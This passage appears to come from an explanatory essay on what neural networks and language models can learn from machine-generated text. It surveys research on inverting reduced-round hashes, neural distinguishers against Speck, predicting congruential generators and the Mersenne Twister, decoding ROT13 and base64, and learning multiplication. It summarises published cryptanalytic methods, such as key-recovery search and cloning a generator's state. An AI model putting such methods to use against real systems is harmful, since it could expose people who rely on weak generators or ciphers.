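Each repetition of the mixing step is called a round. SHA-256, for example, keeps eight 32-bit words in memory. Every round computes two new words from the old ones and a piece of the message, and shifts the other six along one place. After the first round, six of the eight words don't depend on the message. After four rounds they all do, and the remaining 60 rounds make that dependence very complicated.

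An attack on the full version usually fails, which reveals little. Some attacks succeed against versions with fewer rounds, so researchers can measure a design's safety margin by how many rounds the best attack breaks. But the difficulty can rise steeply with each added round. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known attacks on the AES cipher take about $2^{16}$ operations for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{100}$ for seven. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so breaking five of them takes far less than half the work of breaking all ten.

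### Inverting a few rounds of a hash

Suppose a network takes a digest as input and outputs a candidate message. A program could hash the candidate and train the network to make the two digests match. This fails with ordinary bits, because a slight change in the network's output either leaves the message unchanged or flips a whole bit. The mismatch between the digests therefore stays constant or jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

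Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, replaced ordinary bits with "fuzzy bits", which can take any value from 0 to 1. The XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, becomes $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$. This formula gives the usual answer for ordinary bits, and for 0.9 and 0.2 it gives 0.74. Redefining every operation in this way makes the hash's output change smoothly with its input, so training can proceed.

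Goncharov tested the networks by rounding their proposals to ordinary bits, hashing them and counting the wrong bits in the digest. The table gives averages over 1,024 digests, with 32 bits of message per round.

| Hash | Rounds kept | Full number | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1 | 64 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| MD5 | 4 | 64 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| SHA-1 | 1 | 80 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
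| SHA-1 | 2 | 80 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SHA-1 | 5 | 80 | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| SHA-256 | 1 | 64 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| SHA-256 | 2 | 64 | 40.8 | 64.1 |
| SHA-256 | 4 | 64 | 110.0 | 128.1 |

(The last column rises because each of these rounds lets the message affect more of the digest. A random message gets about half of the affected bits wrong.)

With four rounds of SHA-256, the network matched 57% of the digest's bits, against 50% for a random message. With seven or eight rounds of SHA-1 and messages of more than 160 bits, it did no better than chance. It found some exact matches when the message was very short. With five rounds of SHA-1 and a 32-bit message, 60 of its 1,024 proposals produced exactly the right digest, but a computer could try all 4.3 billion such messages.

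Most of the difficulty came from addition, where a carry can pass from the lowest digit to the highest. When Goncharov replaced every addition in two-round SHA-1 with XOR, which has no carries, the network inverted all 1,024 digests.

Ordinary algebra does far better on the same problem. The equations in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) show that four-round SHA-256 is easy to invert. The final eight words include every word the four rounds produced, and the starting words are public, so a few additions and subtractions recover the message. The network failed at a task that requires no search, much as networks fail to learn large parities that Gaussian elimination solves quickly.

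Goncharov did not consider the method an attack, and later progress on SHA-256 has come from other techniques. The attacks that Wain lists for comparison use algebra, logic solvers and clever searches, not trained networks. Wain's algebraic method finds a message for any chosen 19-round digest in a median of about 20 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation. For 20 rounds it takes 9 to 22 hours on one graphics processor. Theoretical attacks reach 47 of the 64 rounds but need $2^{255.6}$ evaluations, only about a quarter fewer than the $2^{256}$ of a brute-force search.

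### Telling a cipher's output from random

Detecting that a text came from a cipher is much easier than decrypting it. *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019) presented networks that do this for Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Each example is a pair of encrypted blocks. In half of the examples, the two original blocks differ in one particular bit, and in the other half they are unrelated. The network receives only the encrypted blocks and has to classify the pair as one kind or the other.

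A good cipher spreads a one-bit difference over the whole block in a way that looks random, but after only a few rounds some pattern remains. The networks were right about 93% of the time with five rounds, 79% with six, 62% with seven and 51.4% with eight, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A predictor that is right 93% of the time and assigns that probability to its answers has a loss 0.63 bits per answer lower than guessing. At 51.4%, the difference is about 0.0006 bits. According to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), the networks still outperformed the traditional statistical method on five to eight rounds.

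An attacker can use even a weak detector to find a key. The cipher derives a separate key for each round, so the attacker guesses the last round's key, undoes that round, and gives the results to the network. The right guess leaves pairs encrypted with one fewer round, which the network recognises more often. Some wrong guesses close to the right one also raise the network's score, so the attacker can improve a guess gradually instead of trying every possibility. Gohr used this kind of search to attack 11 rounds of Speck, and the published code, *deep speck*, includes settings for a practical attack on 12.

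Later teams extended these attacks to 13 rounds, and then to 14 by trying every possible key for one more round. Fluri and colleagues also report that the best known attack of any kind reaches 14 of the 22 rounds and would take about $2^{60.6}$ operations.

Much of the recent work adapts Gohr's approach or reduces the computation it needs. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) applies deep learning to two other small ciphers. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* restricts the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1, so that simple logic can replace its multiplications. Faster detectors reduce the computation needed for an attack, but they don't by themselves reveal structure in the later rounds.

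### Linear congruential generators

Random-number generators are closer to the task of a language model, because the network has to predict the next item from the ones before it. The simplest common type is the multiply-and-add rule, or linear congruential generator:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences with many values of the multiplier $a$ and the increment $c$. They tested the models on new values, so the models had to infer them from the sequence. When the modulus $m$ stayed the same throughout, the method worked for moduli up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. With a modulus of 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough.

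The generator from earlier, with $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and $m = 16$, shows what the models exploited. Its sequence begins

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0.

The numbers alternate between odd and even, so the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps. The lowest two digits repeat every four steps, and the lowest three every eight. To predict the ninth number, a model can copy the last three digits of the number eight places back, which is 7, or 0111 in binary. The first digit flips every eight steps in this sequence, so the ninth number is 1111, or 15.

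Tao and colleagues found that their models did the same. For a modulus of 2,048, accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where another binary digit starts to repeat. When the researchers scored each binary digit separately, the low digits became predictable first. The models received each number as a single token that didn't show its binary digits, so they learned the binary representation on their own.

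With this method, gradient descent can make partial progress, which a hash does not allow. A number below 2,048 has 11 binary digits, so a model that can copy only the lowest three reduces its loss from 11 bits to 8. Each further digit it copies reduces the loss by another bit.

With algebra, $a$ and $c$ can be found from much less data. The first three numbers above differ by −1 and −5, so $a$ must be 5, and then $c$ must be 3. The models needed a context that grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus. They had learned a method that uses more of the sequence than necessary but improves one digit at a time.

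For moduli such as 7,776, which is $2^5 \times 3^5$, the models used remainders and digits based on both 2 and 3. Tao and colleagues describe this as learning to factorise the modulus. This is much easier than recovering two large primes from their product, because the factors are tiny and the modulus was the same in every training sequence.

In a harder version, the models had to predict sequences with moduli that were absent from training. They succeeded for moduli up to $2^{16}$ by first estimating the modulus from the sequence and then using its factors. They needed at least three layers, and accuracy dropped sharply with fewer.

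### Permuted congruential generators

A permuted congruential generator hides these regular digits. It updates a hidden number by the linear rule, then outputs a scrambled part of it. One version with a 16-bit hidden number combines the number's first eight bits with its last eight by XOR, then rotates the result by an amount that depends on the hidden number's first three bits. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, uses a 128-bit generator of this family by default.

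In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained a separate model on each of several 16-bit versions of the generator. These models predicted the next 8-bit output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs from a generator with a new multiplier and increment. A single model trained on all the versions together exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 outputs, although it first had to identify which version had produced the sequence. Unlike published attacks, the transformers did not need to know the multiplier in advance.

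Their most striking result came from a generator that printed only the top bit of its 16-bit hidden number, without scrambling it. The model predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is possible because the earlier bits leave little information missing. There are 16,384 suitable multipliers, 32,768 increments and 65,536 starting numbers, which make $2^{45}$ possible sequences. An entire sequence has at most 45 bits of entropy, so the remaining difficulty is in computing the next bit from the earlier ones.

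A model needed to see about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ outputs to reach 90% accuracy on one scrambled version with modulus $m$. That is 128 outputs for a modulus of $2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $2^{22}$, the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. If the same rule held for NumPy's modulus of $2^{128}$, a model would need about 9 billion billion outputs. The experiments cover far too narrow a range to establish that the rule holds there, but they give no reason to think the method threatens the full-sized generator.

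Training also became harder as the modulus grew. For moduli of $2^{20}$ and above, the loss of a model trained from scratch barely changed within 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when Tao and Barkeshli started from a model that had already learned a smaller modulus and, at first, mixed in a few sequences from the smaller generator. The model could reuse what it had learned because the small and large generators share the same structure. Its accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two. The largest model had only 52 million parameters.

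### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, which Python's `random` module uses, has a much larger internal state than small congruential generators, with 624 words of 32 bits each. It computes each new word from three old ones using shifts and XOR, then scrambles the word for output. A claim that transformers can predict it therefore sounds more impressive than the results for the smaller generators.

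Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, report near-perfect accuracy at simulating the Mersenne Twister, but they measured it on the training data. They shortened the outputs to 8, 12 or 16 bits and trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of 256 numbers in the 8-bit case and 4,096 in the others. A sequence of 256 8-bit numbers takes up only 256 bytes, which a network of that size can easily memorise. The generator's rule connects each word to one 624 places earlier, so a run of 256 outputs contains no instance of the rule.

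The paper also reports a "prediction attack" with an accuracy of 70 to 80% on 8-bit and 12-bit outputs. If the model hadn't seen those outputs in training, this would be far above chance, which is 1 in 256 for 8 bits. But the paper gives few details beyond the ratio of training to test data, and doesn't explain how it kept the test sequences separate. Its conclusion describes the output of its transformer-based generators as resistant to prediction attacks, although they imitate the same Mersenne Twister. These results don't establish that a transformer discovered the rule.

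An earlier paper, *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning* (Hassan, 2021), made the task easier by giving a network the three old words that the rule uses and training it to produce the new one. The network had to learn a short function of 96 bits, but it didn't have to find out which of the 624 earlier words mattered.

Even success would not amount to breaking a one-way function. Cryptopals' *Clone an MT19937 RNG from its output*, a programming exercise, explains how to copy the generator from 624 full outputs. The programmer reverses the scrambling of each output, loads the results into a new generator and runs it. The exercise then asks what would happen if the generator passed every output through a cryptographic hash, which would remove this easy way to recover its internal state.

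### Full-strength algorithms at the end of 2026

In all these successes, either the output contained a visible trace of the process that made it, or a partly correct answer scored better than a wrong one. Both were true of the congruential generators. The designers of SHA-256 and AES used enough rounds to remove such traces, and no published experiment has trained a network that succeeds against the full number of rounds.

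General-purpose language models can also attack cryptography by reading a design and writing a program to break it. They draw on mathematics and published attacks instead of learning to predict the algorithm's output. Fluri and colleagues gave five models 142 schemes, nearly all without a known practical attack. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 36% of the easiest weakened versions and 9% of the full-strength ones. Together the models broke 14 full-strength schemes, but only two because of a flaw in the design. Most of the others had programming errors in their reference code.

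One of the two flawed designs was SpoC, a candidate in a NIST competition. When it encrypted an empty message, it skipped an initial mixing step, so an attacker could recover the whole 128-bit key after two queries. The models exploited the missing step without having to find a weakness in the mixing function.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic announced a better attack, found with Claude, on a version of AES with fewer rounds. Aumasson, a cryptographer, notes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the attack covers seven of the ten rounds and poses no threat to AES. He thinks it may be more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

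In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that tests of AI models had exposed further weaknesses in internet cryptography. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) connects the weaknesses to a warning from the US National Security Agency and reports that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). If so, they probably don't include a practical way to invert SHA-256, because so much of the internet relies on it.

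## Base64, ROT13 and simple ciphers

Anyone can decode much of the machine-encoded text on the web. Forum users hide spoilers in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and programs put images and settings into web pages as base64. Language models learned both codes from web text, apparently without deliberate teaching. At first, they learned common codes better than rare ones.

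### Three codes for "cat"

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying ROT13 again restores "cat". ROT13 is one of 25 shift ciphers, also called Caesar ciphers because Julius Caesar used a shift of three. A shift of two turns "cat" into "ecv", and moving each letter back two places reverses it. The same short program handles all 25 shifts.

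Base64 regroups bits instead of moving letters. The three bytes of "cat", 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100, become four groups of six bits:

`011000 110110 000101 110100`

Base64 encodes `cat` as `Y2F0`. It divides text into groups whose boundaries can fall inside letters, so the code for a word depends on where the word starts. For example, `a cat` becomes `YSBjYXQ=`, which doesn't contain `Y2F0`. The equals sign pads an incomplete group. Someone who wanted to memorise base64 word by word would need at least three versions of every word.

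A model can lower its loss on such text in small steps, which a hash doesn't allow. It can first learn to recognise the code. Each base64 character is one of 64, so this alone brings the loss down to 6 bits per character. The model can then learn common fragments. ROT13 turns "the" into "gur", and records in JSON, a common data format, usually start with a brace and a quotation mark, which base64 turns into `eyJ`. Once the model can decode the preceding text, it can predict the rest about as well as it predicts ordinary text.

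In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in their Transformer Circuits Thread that they had seen the recognition step in a one-layer model. One pattern in the model's internal activity appeared mostly in base64 strings and raised the probability of tokens typical of base64. Another responded to single digits in these strings.

### GPT-4 and the common shifts

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sentences from a news site in each of the 25 shift ciphers. The prompts specified the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, and 51% with ROT13. It decoded 2% with a shift of two and less than 3% with each of the other shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with ROT13 and none with any other shift.

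A person who can undo shifts of one and three can also undo a shift of two, but these shifts are not equally common in training text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the most common shifts were one, three and thirteen, and ROT13 appeared about 60 times as often as a shift of two.

GPT-4's performance doesn't match frequency perfectly, because it did better on shifts of one and three than on ROT13, by far the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's corpus may have differed from C4. They also note that ROT13 appears mostly in forums, while the other two shifts appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. This could matter because an explanation usually prints the message next to its encoded version, while a forum spoiler usually doesn't.

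*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier success rate of 77% on simple ciphers. Such an average depends heavily on which ciphers the test includes.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the hidden message. On ROT13, it fell from 51% to 13% when the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the result. They also changed single words in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 wrote "others" for "otters" in a sentence about the need to collaborate with otters, and "own" for "owl" in the phrase "a bridge of their owl".

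Bayes' rule explains these errors. The probability of a message given its code is proportional to the probability of the code given the message, times the probability of the message. In ROT13, "otters" is "bggref" and "others" is "bguref", which differ by one letter. If "others" is 10,000 times more likely in that sentence, a predictor should choose "otters" only if its reading of that letter favours "otters" by more than 10,000 to one. GPT-4's reading fell short of that threshold, which a perfect decoder would meet.

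When GPT-4 could hardly read the code, its answers depended almost entirely on how probable a message was. With a shift of ten, it decoded one sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Its answers at that shift were on average 68 single-character edits from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for ROT13.

Knowing English helps a model decode text but not encode it. In ROT13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, so a model that simply applied the rule would do equally well at both. But GPT-4 encoded 21% of the ordinary sentences correctly, less than half its score for decoding.

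### Memory, a single pass or a scratchpad

A model could decode a message by recalling memorised fragments, applying a general procedure in a single pass, or writing the letters one at a time on a scratchpad. Memory should work best for common codes and common words. A general procedure should work about equally well for every shift, and for nonsense as well as for English. If the model relies on the scratchpad, it should fail when it can't write the letters down.

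GPT-4's results in the 2023 tests seem to come mostly from memory. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) then tested how much a scratchpad helps with seven-letter words. Without one, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts. When it wrote out each decoded letter before giving its answer, it averaged 32%.

The pattern of errors suggests that GPT-4 was counting through the alphabet and sometimes miscounting. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, a shift that a model can undo by moving each letter one place forwards. With shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters were the ones GPT-4 would have reached by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

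The scratchpad helped only when the model wrote out the actual letters. Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. Its accuracy fell to about what it had been without a scratchpad, even when they told it to think of the correct letter each time.

Memory still helped alongside the scratchpad. ROT13 needs the most counting of any shift, but accuracy jumped there. The researchers compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote with its final answers, on 100 common words and 100 nonsense words for each of two shifts:

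| Cipher and words | Wrong letters on the scratchpad | Of these, right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROT13, common words | 84 | 55 |
| ROT13, nonsense | 84 | 19 |
| Shift of four, common words | 74 | 34 |
| Shift of four, nonsense | 79 | 1 |

With common words, the model can correct a decoding mistake by choosing the nearest real word. This doesn't work for nonsense like "xcbrouw", but GPT-4 still decoded 19 nonsense words from ROT13, compared with only one from a cipher with a shift of four. It probably learned another way to decode ROT13 from text written in it. It could still have memorized how to decode particular letter groups, because the researchers built their nonsense words from groups that are single tokens.

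The best evidence for a general procedure comes from studying a model's internals. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The model applied the same pattern to new sums. They traced the extra step to six attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head contributed part of the "add one" operation. For example, one raised the score of the next number up, while another raised the scores of all the larger digits. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with their output on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero.

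The same six heads also helped with shift ciphers. Given examples such as c → e and x → z, the model could shift a new letter by two, but its accuracy dropped substantially without those heads. Memorised ROT13 fragments can't explain this, since the model used the same mechanism for addition. Accuracy didn't drop to zero, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The test also used single letters and gave examples of the shift. Shifting a whole sentence is harder, partly because most tokens contain several letters, which the model has to shift all at once.

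Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap between knowing the rule and applying it. They asked GPT-4o for a table of letter substitutions, followed by the decoded or encoded message. Nearly all the tables were in a valid format, and all of those were correct, but with a shift of nine only 2% of the messages were right. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the tables instead of reasoning them out. The asterisk experiment suggests another explanation, that a table of the whole alphabet doesn't make the model write out the letters of the message in order.

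### How much frequency still matters

When Musawi and Lu let GPT-4o answer freely, it wrote out the letters when decoding. It decoded all 25 English messages with a shift of three, 80% with a shift of six and 68% with a shift of nine, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the random-letter messages. When they allowed only the final answer, its scores on English messages, averaged over encoding and decoding, were 64%, 11% and 4%. Writing out the letters therefore made the shift's frequency matter much less, but the model still relied on the message being English.

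Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems on a long scratchpad, reduced the dependence further. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. On the most predictable sentences, o1-preview did about as well with a shift of 12 as with ROT13. GPT-4 had almost completely failed with a shift of 12. For o1-preview, ROT13 was still easier when the sentences were less predictable, and the rarer shift took far more scratchpad tokens. Its overall accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable.

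Small tests of other reasoning models in early 2025 gave mixed results. Musawi and Lu report that QwQ-32B failed to decode any nonsense messages, because it kept rejecting its answers for not being English until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one nonsense message they tried. When they asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of three, it got one letter wrong once and swapped two neighbouring letters the other four times. Its scratchpad had the right letters, so it made the mistakes when putting them together.

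*CipherBank* (2025) also found a large gap between reasoning models and ordinary chatbots on a wider set of decryption problems. As late as May 2026, the test set in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) classed ROT13 as easy, other shifts as medium and invented letter substitutions as hard. That ranking reflects what the test set's designers expected. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced the scores above, so those scores are better evidence of the direction of change than of what models can do now.

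Frequency matters even less for a model that can run code. GPT-4o's decoding programs gave the right answer every time Musawi and Lu ran them, whatever the shift or message.

### Base64 without a scratchpad

Base64 provides stronger evidence that models can carry out a procedure without a scratchpad. *Base64Bench*, a test posted on LessWrong in October 2025, asked models to encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to long random keys, without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. Counting answers at least 95% similar to the correct string raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6%.

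Small models could handle common words and familiar technical text but not random strings, which suggests that they relied mostly on memorised fragments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it can't have seen before, and decoded 58%. A string of that length has about 43 groups of three characters, so if errors are independent, encoding 42% of the strings perfectly requires getting about 98% of the groups right.

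The results on random strings don't quite rule out memorization. There are 238,328 possible groups of three letters or digits, and a large model might be able to store the codes for most of them. It could also store much less, because the first base64 character in each group depends only on the first byte, the second on the first two bytes, the third on the last two, and the fourth only on the last. A model that has learned the four small rules for these characters has learned base64, whether we call the rules fragments or a procedure. *Base64Bench* takes the results as a sign of "something algorithmic", but to find out which method a model uses, we would have to examine its internals, as Ye and colleagues did with Gemma-2.

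The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learned Base64 because it helps them predict the many web pages that contain it. This is plausible, although the tested models were also trained further after pretraining, which may have improved the skill. If the explanation is right, models learned from machine-encoded text to do something few people ever do without a computer.

Still, base64 is weak evidence that prediction can give a model an ability its sources lacked, because the program that encoded the text had already regrouped the bits, and reversing that is just as easy. It is better evidence about when training can teach a model to do what a program does. Base64 is common, and each small rule that a model learns lowers its loss. A cipher that shifts letters by two is just as easy to learn in steps, but it was too rare for GPT-4 to have learned it. A hash digest has no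 such small rules to learn, however often digests appear in the corpus.

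## Arithmetic that a calculator produced

An invoice might contain the line "37 chairs at $48.95: $1,811.15". A spreadsheet calculated the total, and the page shows none of the steps. The quantity and price determine the total, so, as with base64, the model only has to repeat the machine's calculation. But long multiplication takes many more steps than encoding three letters, and the model has to predict each token of the answer in a single pass.

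### Columns and carries

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the results in columns. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, express this as a formula. Number the digits $a_i$ and $b_j$ of the two factors from the right, starting at 0. If $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before, then column $k$ has the total

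$$T_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i},$$

where digits beyond the left end of a number count as 0. The last digit of $T_k$ goes into the answer, and any remaining digits form the carry $r_k$ into the next column.

For 4,873 × 6,295 = 30,675,535, the columns are:

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×9 + 7×5 | 62 | 1 | 63 | 3 |
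| Hundreds | 3×2 + 7×9 + 8×5 | 109 | 6 | 115 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3×6 + 7×2 + 8×9 + 4×5 | 124 | 11 | 135 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 7×6 + 8×2 + 4×9 | 94 | 13 | 107 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×6 + 4×2 | 56 | 10 | 66 | 6 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When two long numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of two digits, while the thousands digit depends on ten, four in its own column and six more through the carry. You can't get the thousands digit from a rough estimate of the answer or from the last digits of the two factors.

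The leftmost digit of a product comes first in the text. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) points out that computing this digit requires an accurate carry from every column. For example, 4,999 × 6,001 is 29,998,999, but 4,999 × 6,002 is 30,003,998, so changing the last digit of one factor can change the first digit of the product. Such cases are uncommon. An estimate within 1% of the product of two random four-digit numbers leaves the first digit uncertain only about 8% of the time. The first digit is therefore usually easy to predict, even though it is among the hardest to get right every time.

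### GPT-3, GPT-4 and longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which paired two three-digit numbers or a two-digit number with a four-digit one. The model did almost perfectly on new problems of the same sizes, but Quanta Magazine reports that it got only 2% right when one number had four digits and the other three. Neither training for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, nor training on written-out calculations helped with larger problems. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations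 they had seen, not applying a general method. The models had also learned shortcuts, such as predicting a product's first digits from the first digits of its factors.

A small transformer that fails on unfamiliar sizes may still be able to do the calculation. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, on about 800,000 problems of each size. The examples at first included the written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They then gradually deleted the steps, a few tokens at a time, until only the question and answer remained. The table shows the percentage of products that the resulting model and others got exactly right.

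| Model | Writes steps? | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given five examples | No | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, given five examples | Yes | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on bare products | No | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually deleted | No | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The tests show that the network had enough capacity for the whole calculation, and that it had to be shown the steps to learn it. They used numbers of the same sizes as the training, so they don't show whether the model could handle longer ones.

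### Why training on bare products stalls

Bai and colleagues examined why the steps matter so much. They trained a two-layer transformer on products of two four-digit numbers, without the intermediate steps. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. The model quickly learned the units, the tens and the leftmost digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. By then all the remaining gradient came from those four digits, yet their loss did not fall. A 12-layer model stalled in the same way.

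Gradually deleting written steps, as Deng's team had done, raised accuracy to 100%. The researchers also trained a model without written steps to predict the column's total at each digit, such as 135 for the thousands column above, and it reached 99%. One reason may be that the total gives partial credit. An estimate of 130 is penalized less than 100 because it is closer to 135, but its last digit, 0, is as wrong as any other incorrect digit.

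In the model that had learned from deleted steps, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token. The second layer then collected the products needed for the current column. A two-layer network can therefore multiply four-digit numbers without a scratchpad, although gradient descent didn't find this solution from the answers alone.

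Bai and colleagues say that a larger model doesn't help, but they used only 80,800 training examples. GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy with ten times as many examples, after ordinary pretraining on text. Deng and colleagues also list a 2-billion-parameter model, MathGLM-2B, that got 95% of four-digit products right without writing out intermediate steps. Training on bare products seems unreliable and inefficient, but not hopeless.

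The layout of the text can matter as much as the steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model on a million four-digit products. It reached 1% accuracy with the digits written together and 89%, in the best of three runs, with spaces between them. It learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

The model used the space before each digit to work out the carry. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at one space with its state from a problem with a different carry. For the thousands digit, the answer changed as the new carry required in 95 to 100% of cases. Most of the remaining errors were off by one. The test can't distinguish the carry from the column's total. The spaces also give the model about twice as many passes, and the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit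 of a token reserved for the carry.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard to learn because numbers are written in a line. Wei arranged the products of individual binary digits in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to six bits and then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. But the grid already contained all the products of individual digits, the training data showed the correct grid after each step, and the network could take more steps for longer numbers. Text that gives only the final product, such as an invoice total, provides none of this help, so Wei's result also suggests that such products are hard to learn because the steps are missing.

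### Reversed digits and the order of learning

Writing the last digit first lets a model work in the order people use on paper. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that this greatly reduced the data needed to learn addition, because each digit then depends on only two input digits and a carry. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* applied the idea to multiplication and padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length.

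Reversing the digits isn't enough for multiplication, since the model that stalled in Bai and colleagues' experiment already read and wrote its digits in reverse. Wei cites earlier work that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0 to 99.9% by combining reversed digits with deeper networks, training that progressed from short numbers to long ones, and a better balance of examples.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned more slowly when they wrote the answer's digits in reverse than in the ordinary order. With either order, they learned the leading digit first and the units last.

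The researchers explain this by correlations between single digits. A large hundreds digit in one number makes a large sum more likely, so a model can start learning from that correlation immediately. The units digit of the sum is more like parity, because knowing three of the four units digits reveals nothing about it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the sum's leading digit with a random one, the models failed to learn most of the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

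Products are different because their units digit correlates with the units digit of each factor. For example, if either factor is even, so is the product. When the task was to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the product's digits from both ends towards the middle. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) had found the same pattern in products of a five-digit and a one-digit number, where carries that spanned several columns were learned last.

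### How models add in a single pass

Models that have learned to add don't seem to use the method taught in school. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises several studies of their internals, which found that language models represent a number partly by its approximate size and partly by its position on repeating cycles, like the hands of a clock.

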